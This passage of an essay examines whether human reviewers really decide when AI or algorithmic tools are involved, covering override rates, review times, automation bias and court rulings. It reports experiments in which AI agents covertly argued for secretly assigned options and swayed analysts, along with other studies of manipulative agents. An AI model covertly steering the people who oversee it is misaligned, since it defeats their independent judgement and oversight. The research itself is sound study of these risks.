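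To measure directly whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.

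The other 910 testers let a wrong output through. Some presumably clicked without reading the command, and others may have read it and not seen the danger. Only the first group was rubber-stamping, because the second had at least formed a judgement. The results don't separate the two groups. The distinction hardly matters to a company that relies on the prompt to stop accidents, but it does matter for the question of who decided.

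About 17 per cent of testers who met the planted command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different groups of people. Testers may well wear down as the prompts pile up, but those who got through 50 may have been clicking faster from the start.

Developers at work might do better or worse than the testers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell how far their 13.6 per cent exceeds their baseline refusal rate. Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of their prompts, which suggests that the testers were noticing something, but these are different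 groups of people.

The 97 per cent figure is also limited because it covers only the commands that still produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off altogether. Users who have stopped reviewing in these ways drop out of the count, so the approval rate understates how much people rely on the tool. An office that let its model settle simple claims automatically and counted overrides only on the rest would have the same gap in its figures.

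### A screening tool with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers something close to a planted error in real work. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. From August 2016, a predictive model gave them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, using administrative records to estimate the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If a child's score for removal reached 18, the call was labeled "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

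For a while, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen. After they removed calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, their data covered 11,802 referrals.

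The workers did not blindly follow the screen, since they treated calls with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was correct. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Calls that should have had the mandatory label went to investigation at roughly the same rate whatever score was displayed.

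The workers did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58 per cent of the calls that would have received the mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71 per cent of such calls, while the share of all calls screened in stayed at about 45 per cent. So the scores changed which families the county investigated, but the workers' own judgment still counted.

The formula applies if we treat the mandatory label as the output. Workers screened in 66 per cent of the calls that carried the label, so they overrode it 34 per cent of the time. They screened in 57 per cent of the calls that carried it by mistake, so they overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels. The overall rate of 34 per cent is an average of $d$, the override rate for wrong labels, and $f$, the rate for correct ones. Since $d$ is 43 per cent, $f$ must be below 34 per cent. The workers therefore overrode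 wrong labels more often than correct ones, by at least nine percentage points, but they still followed more than half of the wrong labels.

A label counts as wrong here if the county's software miscalculated it. Such a label could still be right about the family, and a worker may have had good reason to investigate the call. Some evidence suggests that the workers were also right about the families. Among the calls they screened in with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers later offered services in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

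The call workers may have managed this without noticing that any score was faulty. They had heard the call, and they could still look up the family's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined after the tool was introduced would do as well, but their data end in December 2017 and can't answer that. Most of the errors were small, and because the researchers were studying an unplanned fault after the fact, they couldn't vary the conditions to see which mattered.

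Green (2022) is much less hopeful about human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policy documents that call for such oversight. He argues that most of the research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. In his view, the policies give agencies a false sense of security and let them shift blame for an algorithm's mistakes onto front-line staff. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its oversight works before using the algorithm, and an override rate alone wouldn't provide that evidence.

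The Allegheny County results contradict Green's claim less than they seem to, because that claim is about reliability. The call workers used their own judgement, which is what deciding requires, but they were poor at catching mistaken labels. Even if an agency truthfully says that a person decides every case, a claimant may be wrong to conclude that a person will catch the mistakes.

### Override rates in public services

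From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The tool was a points system based on 24 questions, not a trained model, and a counsellor could change the result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites ministry figures from the tool's early days showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, and that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. An official could truthfully have said either that about half the counsellors had overruled the tool or that counsellors almost never did. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, so a rate of 0.58 per cent works out at one or two changes per counsellor on average.

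To overrule the tool, the counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it registered every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which covers the tool's withdrawal in 2019 after a constitutional court ruling, adds that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override the results even though they were critical of the algorithm.

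A counsellor may think a profile is wrong but approve it because she is afraid of her supervisor. She has formed a judgement, but it could not have led her to refuse the profile. She is therefore rubber-stamping as much as a colleague who never looked at it. The detection rate doesn't distinguish between the two, because it measures how many errors people stop, not how many they notice. Training her to read files more carefully would waste money, since the obstacle is her supervisor.

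Poland's national average also hid differences between job centres like those between Office A and Office B. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer made the final decision in many places, while in others its result was only one part of a broader assessment.

Some counsellors influenced the result without overriding it. They filled in 16 of the 24 answers themselves during an interview, often by fitting what the person had said to a list that didn't include it. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness. One counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" when she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address, and as a lack of job-seeking skills when she thought the problem was hygiene. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe another approach, in which the counsellor made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever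 score the tool gave.

An override rate misses judgements that people make while entering the data, because there is no output to override yet. A job centre could have an override rate of zero even though its counsellors had steered many of the results. This also casts some doubt on the third premise, that the input doesn't depend on what people do with the output, since counsellors may choose the answers with a particular profile in mind.

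A high override rate can mislead too. In the United States, officers who supervise people after a federal conviction can change the risk level that an assessment tool assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly all of these changes raised the person's risk level, and that officers moved a substantial number of people, especially those convicted of sex offences, into the highest categories. According to the paper's subtitle, this happened "without any improvements in prediction".

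Unlike the caseworkers in Office B, who rejected files at random, these officers formed views about the people in front of them and acted on those views. Their judgement didn't predict reoffending any better than the tool did. But a person can hold real authority and use it badly, so even a reviewer whose $d$ is no higher than her $f$ may be the one making the decision. To rule that out, an inspector would have to know why she overrode the outputs she did.

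Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Staff consult the ratings when they consider parole, leave and changes in the conditions of a sentence. About a hundred staff members act as validators, confirming or changing the ratings. Jordi Camps, a justice official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* (about 2021) that the validators' result matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". His estimate, which is not a published count, implies an override rate of at most 5 per cent.

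An official report from 2014 found that RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77 per cent of the people who went on to reoffend, and a low rating to 57 per cent of those who didn't. So between 23 and 43 per cent of the ratings were wrong, whatever share of prisoners reoffended. Since $d$ is at most $r/e$, validators who changed 5 per cent of the ratings could have corrected at most just over a fifth of the wrong ones. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different years and Catalonia later adjusted the cut-off points to reduce false alarms.

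Judging validators by what happened after release is also unfair, because they didn't know it when they reviewed the rating. If a prisoner rated high-risk stays out of trouble, that doesn't prove the rating was mistaken, just as a dry afternoon doesn't prove that a 60 per cent chance of rain was a bad forecast. The counterfactual test is whether the reviewer would have stopped a wrong output, but when outputs are predictions about people, it is often unclear at the time of the review which ones are wrong.

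*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) shows how common the unclear cases can be. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build a set of models that were about equally accurate. The models gave conflicting predictions for roughly 30 per cent of the people in the test data, most of whom were close to the dividing line between the two predictions. A validator who overrides a rating for one of these people may only be replacing one defensible answer with another, which fits neither $d$ nor $f$. Singh and Castillo suggest giving such prisoners the benefit of the doubt by using whichever model assigns the lowest risk.

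The 95 per cent also covers only prisoners who have a rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time. Either nobody had carried one out or it had expired after six months. People also made decisions about those prisoners, but without a current RisCanvi rating to agree or disagree with.

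An AI output can still influence a case after a recorded override. Singh and Castillo mention reports of several cases in which a prison's evaluation team lowered a prisoner's high score from the RisCanvi tool and gave reasons, but prosecutors cited the original score at the parole proceedings to oppose release.

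## How closely the human reviews the output

Review depth is how much a person independently examines an AI output before acting on it. An override rate shows how often reviewers change outputs, but not how much they examine the ones they accept.

An inspector can't directly measure how deeply someone reviews an output, but she can observe several things related to it. If a model recommends refusing a self-employed person's claim, for example, she could measure how long the caseworker kept the file open. She could check whether he opened the claimant's bank statements or only the model's summary of them, and whether he noted his own view before the recommendation appeared. She could also test whether he knows enough about self-employed income to spot a mistake, and find out what happened to the last colleague who rejected the model's recommendation.

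Time is the easiest of these to collect, because most software logs it, and it has got at least two organisations into trouble.

### Seconds per case

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on the company's list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

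The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so it doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. The figure comes from internal documents, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. The conclusion hardly depends on this figure, though. According to the same documents, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

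Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but gave no further details. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that the software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), was neither AI nor an algorithm, that it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that its refusals made up less than 1 per cent of all claims. Cigna added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. These points may all be true, but they don't address how long a doctor spent on a refusal.

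Whether PxDx is AI does matter for who decided. People who write a list that pairs tests with diagnoses can work out its effects in advance, as they could with a rule that refuses anyone with savings above £20,000. So the people who wrote Cigna's list came close to deciding the claims themselves, before a doctor signed anything. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed its refusals. On his account, the people who decided weren't the ones who signed the letters. Maryland's law on employers' health plans calls for an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, and the state's insurance regulator wrote that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

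Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, and a judge dismissed part of the case. According to Cigna's (2025) formal answer to the complaint, the judge dismissed every plaintiff's claim under the provision for recovering unpaid benefits, and two other claims for three named plaintiffs. Cigna denies the remaining allegations. The judge was deciding whether the complaint made out a legal case, so the ruling did not establish whether any doctor had opened a file.

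A reviewer who opens the file can still make a bad decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor, who had apparently looked further than the first, upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find one. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified.

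The other well-known figure comes from an April 2024 investigation into the war in Gaza by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. They interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was male, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the army let them rely on the software after a check of several hundred of its targets found that about nine in ten were correct.

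The army replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officer's account could be true even if the directives do require this, because analysts may not follow them. The two sides disagree about what the software is for. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer's description of his own work, which is weaker evidence than Cigna's internal spreadsheet.

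The time a caseworker spends on a file can more easily show that he didn't review it than that he did. Even then, an inspector has to know what the caseworker needed to look at. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs over eight minutes for a file of 2,000 words, so a caseworker who had it open for five seconds didn't read it. He may still have reviewed the claim properly, because if the claimant is too young for the benefit, the date of birth settles the claim, and he can check a date in five seconds.

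If their former colleagues are right, Cigna's doctors had no patient record in front of them, so their expertise could not have made up for how little time they spent. The army officer's 20 seconds were enough for the one check he says he made, but a man whom the software had confused with a militant would have passed it.

Average review times also leave out the cases nobody opens. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work every week, and Pistillo and colleagues report that staff review about 50 of them. Even if staff spend an hour on each of those 50, nobody sees the rest.

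A long review time is even weaker evidence than a short one of how closely a caseworker reviewed the output. The caseworker may have left the file open over lunch, or may have read every page with the recommendation in mind and found reasons to agree with it. An experiment published in October 2026 suggests that the second possibility is serious.

### Steering people who take their time

Three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, ran the experiment and describe it in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* gives a full account of the design. The researchers recruited analysts with experience in working out causes from data, and 50 of them used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme for its members. The analysts had to make four choices about method,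 each with two reasonable options, such as whether to count every farm in the cooperative or only those that had enrolled.

The researchers secretly assigned each agent one of the two options at random and told it to argue for that option. The agents were not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to back down if the evidence went against their option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the agents had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 81 per cent on which farms to count to 92 per cent on how to measure productivity.

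Because chance picked the agent's side, the result can be turned into a counterfactual. Call the options A and B. When the agent argued for A, about 86 per cent of analysts chose A. When it argued for B, about 14 per cent did. The gap is

$$0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72,$$

so in at least 72 per cent of the choices, the analyst would have gone the other way if the agent had argued the other side. ("At least", because any analyst who picked an option to spite the agent would have narrowed the gap.) The random assignment settled most of the choices, and it did so through the agent.

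Still, the analysts were not rubber-stamping the output. They took a median of 65 minutes over the whole task, and they had arguments to consider. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument has not given up their independence. That seems right. By Simon's test, a person accepts authority by not examining the merits, so many of these analysts accepted none. But they mostly examined the merits that the agent presented. An analyst who hears a good case for measuring yield per hectare, and no equally good case for yield per unit of cost, can think hard and still reach the conclusion the agent's arguments favored.

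The experiment is an awkward middle case for premise 1, because the output settled the matter even though the people who received it did roughly what a careful reviewer should do. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that formal human authorisation guarantees a human decision. The experiment supports that doubt for choices between defensible options, which are common in research and policy. It doesn't show how often the analysts would have accepted a bad proposal, because the researchers excluded such proposals.

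The researchers also deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than usual, and they tested only one task. The influence was weaker on the final recommendation, where 54 per cent of analysts backed expansion when their agent favoured it and 36 per cent when it favoured the other option. According to TecnoAndroid, the effect on the overall recommendation, which included the option of prolonging the programme, was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037), but not at the usual threshold in the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). The researchers' explanation, as reported by Obozrevatel, is that by then the analysts had calculated a result and knew the improvement in productivity the programme had to reach. A fixed standard seems to leave less room for persuasion, although the earlier choices may already have shaped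 the calculation.

In other experiments, the AI did push people towards worse options. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. Those who talked to manipulative agents rated the harmful options higher than before and the best options lower. They nonetheless found the manipulative agents about as sound and informative as the others.

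### Explanations and first impressions

One popular remedy is to have the AI explain itself, to give the reviewer something to check. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues tested this with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's recommendation, and the third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators with AI help were 19 per cent more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejection.

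The group that worked alone provides a baseline, because its members sometimes reached the same judgement as the AI without seeing its recommendation. An agency that reports 90 per cent agreement between its staff and its model has no such baseline, so it can't tell how much of the agreement is deference.

The rationales increased agreement, but they didn't improve decisions more than bare recommendations did. Published accounts differ on whether decisions made with rationales were better than those made by human judgement alone. The conference abstract by Lane and colleagues states that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no AI help. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and written explanations did not. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the explanations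 made evaluators more willing to reject ideas, so they turned away more that experts would have kept.

A caseworker's best reason to overrule an accurate model is that she has information the model lacks, but seeing an explanation of the model's output may make her less likely to use that information. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 752 people, some of whom could see the AI's reasoning. Those who saw it, whether brief or long, trusted the AI more, agreed with it more, and made less use of information that only they had.

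*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see where reviewers looked. Participants who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. They accepted about as many suggestions as before and were no more confident, so an inspector who had only the acceptance rate would have missed the change. Review time is also an unreliable measure, because a log may record two minutes of review when the reviewer spent most of them on the AI's explanation.

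Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the output. Some analysts in the Anthropic experiment had already expressed a preference when the agent made its case. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed. The second figure is a useful baseline because people also change their minds for other reasons. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) argue in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that researchers' ratings of early-stage ideas aren't a fixed standard.

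The gap is 54 points (60 versus 6), compared with 72 for all choices. Having an opinion first seems to reduce the agent's influence without removing it. The comparison is rough because analysts who gave an opinion early probably knew or cared more about the question than those who didn't. Herdağdelen and colleagues would have had to ask a random half of the analysts for their view first to isolate the effect.

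An office that adopts this remedy also loses much of the time it hoped to save. If the Nevada referees had to write their own ruling before reading the tool's, they would be back to doing the whole job. They could instead do this for, say, one case in twenty, and compare those rulings with the ones they made after seeing the draft first.

### Competence and the freedom to refuse

A reviewer who couldn't do the task herself can catch only obvious mistakes. The evidence on whether expertise protects against missed mistakes is mixed. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation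 bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. A hospital that tests its staff without the tool may therefore overestimate how well they review the tool's output.

Experts may also misjudge how much they defer. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices, which swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement. The Anthropic analysts behaved similarly. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent reused at least one of the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent said where it came from. Afterwards, 52 per cent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement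 more than the AI agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that it had influenced them about as much as the rest. An inspector who asks such people how much they relied on the AI may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

People without expertise may also not know when they should have no opinion. TecnoAndroid reports on five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, with 3,132 participants. The participants answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. Far fewer did so when they saw AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what people managed without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little.

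A competent reviewer who has the time may still not feel free to say no. Poland's counsellors had to justify changing the job-centre tool's result, but not accepting it. Cigna's reviewers faced a different kind of pressure. ProPublica found that the company's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened the files would have looked slow, so the scorecard discouraged careful review without anyone having to forbid it.

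At companies that use many AI agents, a slow review delays the agents as well as the reviewer's colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A reviewer who spends an extra hour on a proposal adds to that waiting time, and a manager who wants to reduce it may not ask whether the hour was well spent. An inspector could look for this pressure in how an organisation measures its reviewers, even if it has never disciplined anyone for refusing a proposal.

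### What long use may do to reviewers

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when the machine fails, often at the hardest moments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to people who supervise AI agents.

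They argue that good supervision takes slow, deliberate thought and an accurate picture of what the agent is doing. Agents make both difficult because they produce more material than a person can follow and keep interrupting to ask for permission. Supervisors then fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. Supervisors also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the knowledge needed to notice problems. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect later models, since AI developers commonly train models on human feedback.

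Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and some steps in its argument have better support than others. There is some direct evidence, including Anthropic's test with planted commands, that people approve less carefully as requests pile up. It is harder to show that they lose skill over months or years, because somebody has to measure the same skill before and after. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared different patients in different months, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

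A randomised trial by Anthropic tested whether software developers learn less when they use AI for an unfamiliar task. Those who had AI help scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the material shortly afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked by hand, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Because the trial covered skills that people fail to acquire in one sitting, it is stronger evidence about a new caseworker who has only ever worked with the model than about a veteran who learned the job without it.

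Much of the other evidence is self-reported. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* describes an internal Anthropic study of 132 engineers and researchers, some of whom worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code. They may well be right, but the estate agents show that people can overestimate or underestimate how much their own judgement is affected.

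Reviewers can also start checking less carefully without losing the skill to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* covers work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems fail less often, organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check them. A caseworker who has stopped looking because errors are rare might start again if her manager paid her to find them. A bonus wouldn't help one who no longer remembers how to assess self-employed income, because she would need retraining. Both approve quickly and change little, so their logs look alike. To tell them apart, their manager could give each of them a few dozen files a year without any recommendation and see who can still do the work.

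## Where courts and laws draw the line

Long before any office used AI, judges had to work out who had actually made a decision. Typically, an official with the legal right to decide had followed someone else's opinion. The judges looked at what the official did with the opinion, and sometimes at what an official risked by ignoring it.

### A minister who always agreed

A company called H Lavender and Son wanted planning permission for mining, and Parliament had left the decision to the Minister of Housing and Local Government. His policy in certain reserved areas was to refuse permission whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected, and he refused this application under that policy. In 1970 Mr Justice Willis quashed the refusal. The housing minister had tied his own hands, Willis wrote, so that "it was not he who made the decision for which Parliament made him responsible". The barrister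 Hutchings (2016), in *Delegation of Functions*, treats the case as a classic example of the rule that whoever holds a power must think about how to use it. (The company has nothing to do with the targeting software called Lavender.)

The housing minister was free to consider his colleague's objection. If he had weighed it against the company's case and then refused, Willis would have had no reason to quash the refusal on this ground. The minister went wrong by deciding in advance to refuse whenever his colleague objected. He was in the same position as the caseworker who resolves on Monday to follow every output, except that he was following a person rather than an AI.

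English courts have not always been so strict. The Greater London Council licensed cinemas and let them show any film that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. It had never banned one of those films, so its override rate was zero. But its rules allowed it to, and in 1976 the Court of Appeal held that the council had kept its power because it had this veto. The court looked at formal authority, and by that reasoning Office B could defend itself by pointing out that its caseworkers are allowed to reject a recommendation, even though they never do.

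Hutchings concludes that officials who rely on others must keep the final say and exercise enough independent judgement. In some contexts, he writes, "not a lot" is enough, particularly where the question is technical. An agency with an accurate model would presumably argue that its question is technical, and that its officials therefore need to exercise little judgement of their own.

Judges can disagree about where this line falls, as a 2005 dispute shows. The Audit Commission, which rated English councils, automatically rated a council "weak" if a separate social care inspectorate had given it zero stars. Ealing Council sued and won in the High Court, where Mr Justice Walker called the downgrade "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision", according to Community Care, a magazine for social workers. Cirell and Bennett's *The CPAs Achilles heel* summarises the principle he applied,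 which is that when Parliament gives a body a judgement to make, that body must normally consider for itself the questions that determine the result.

Three months later the Court of Appeal reversed him. Because the inspectorate's system for weighting its scores was transparent and objective, the judges assumed that the Audit Commission was content with the weightings and had adopted them as its own. The commission could work out the effects of the weightings in advance, much like an office that refuses anyone with savings above £20,000.

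That reasoning does not extend easily to a trained model. An office can read a points system, like the one Polish job centres used, and disagree with the points. It can't read the numbers inside a trained model in the same way, so it is harder to say that the office adopted the model's reasons along with its outputs. The office could still adopt the model because of how often it has been right, but the Court of Appeal had more than that to rely on.

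Showing that an official rubber-stamped a decision may not help the person affected. Stratford-upon-Avon's council cabinet adopted a committee's policy that all newly licensed taxis must be wheelchair accessible, but it didn't have enough information to judge the policy. In 2011 the Court of Appeal agreed that the decision was flawed but let it stand because the challenge had come too late. In another case that year, about a nightclub's opening hours, an officer without the proper authority had taken one of the steps. One judge called the complaint an "arid technicality", and the court refused to intervene because nothing suggested that the error had changed the outcome.

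Office A would also have refused most of the claimants whom Office B refuses. A court that took the nightclub approach would probably deny them a remedy unless they showed that a proper review might have ended differently.

### An opinion that was risky to ignore

The US Bureau of Reclamation runs the Klamath Project, a system of lakes, dams and canals that supplies water to farms in Oregon and California. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency whose plans may harm a protected species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which replies with a "biological opinion". In 1992 the Bureau consulted the Service about two endangered fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. The Service replied that the project was likely to jeopardise both, and it proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau said it would comply. Two irrigation districts and the operators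 of two ranches, who expected to get less water, sued the Service but not the Bureau.

In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), ranchers and irrigation districts sued over a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service opinion on how the Bureau of Reclamation should manage reservoir water. The government argued that they had sued the wrong people, since the opinion was advice and the Bureau still decided what to do with the water. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an injury can be traceable to someone who did not take the last step before it happened, if that person had a "determinative or coercive effect" on whoever did.

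Several facts persuaded him that the opinion had such an effect. A federal agency that departs from a biological opinion must put its reasons on record, and finding those reasons usually requires studies of species and habitats that are outside its expertise. If its reasons are wrong, its staff face fines and up to a year in prison for harming a protected species, whereas following the opinion's conditions protects them from these penalties. By the government's own account, agencies "very rarely" went ahead with something the Service had warned against. The Service had also described its conditions to the Bureau as nondiscretionary.

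Scalia treated whether an agency follows an opinion as a separate question from whether it could safely do otherwise. The farmers had to show both that the opinion caused their loss and that it was a "final" action, which in American law means one that ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The government lost on this too, because the opinion worked as a permit, changing what the Bureau could lawfully do to the fish. Scalia contrasted it with two earlier cases in which officials had sent the President a census report and a list of military bases to close. The President was legally free to ignore the list, so sending it had no legal consequences, however likely he was to accept it.

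If Office B's caseworkers follow the model because they are busy, and nobody would mind if they stopped, its recommendations affect claimants in practice but look more like the list of bases in law. If the law protected caseworkers from blame when they followed the model and made them personally liable when they did not, the recommendations would look like the biological opinion. Poland's counsellors were somewhere in between, because they had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it.

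Scalia's ruling allowed the farmers to sue the Service but did not find that the Service had allocated the water. At that stage of the case, the farmers only had to allege their injury, a burden Scalia called "relatively modest".

### The credit score that was a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court documents, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as business secrets. It said that it only provided information and that lenders made the decisions.

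SCHUFA's last point was the central issue in the case. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score was only preparation for the lender's decision, as SCHUFA claimed, OQ had nobody to ask, because SCHUFA had made no decision to explain and the lender generally wouldn't know the logic behind the score.

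The German court that heard her case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, for an interpretation. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effects were significant because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that a score playing "a determining role" in granting credit is itself a decision. Such scoring is prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

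According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. Before the ruling, companies generally believed that Article 22 did not apply to them if a person made the final decision, however heavily that person relied on the score. The court rejected an argument from SCHUFA's lawyers that would also have helped Office B.

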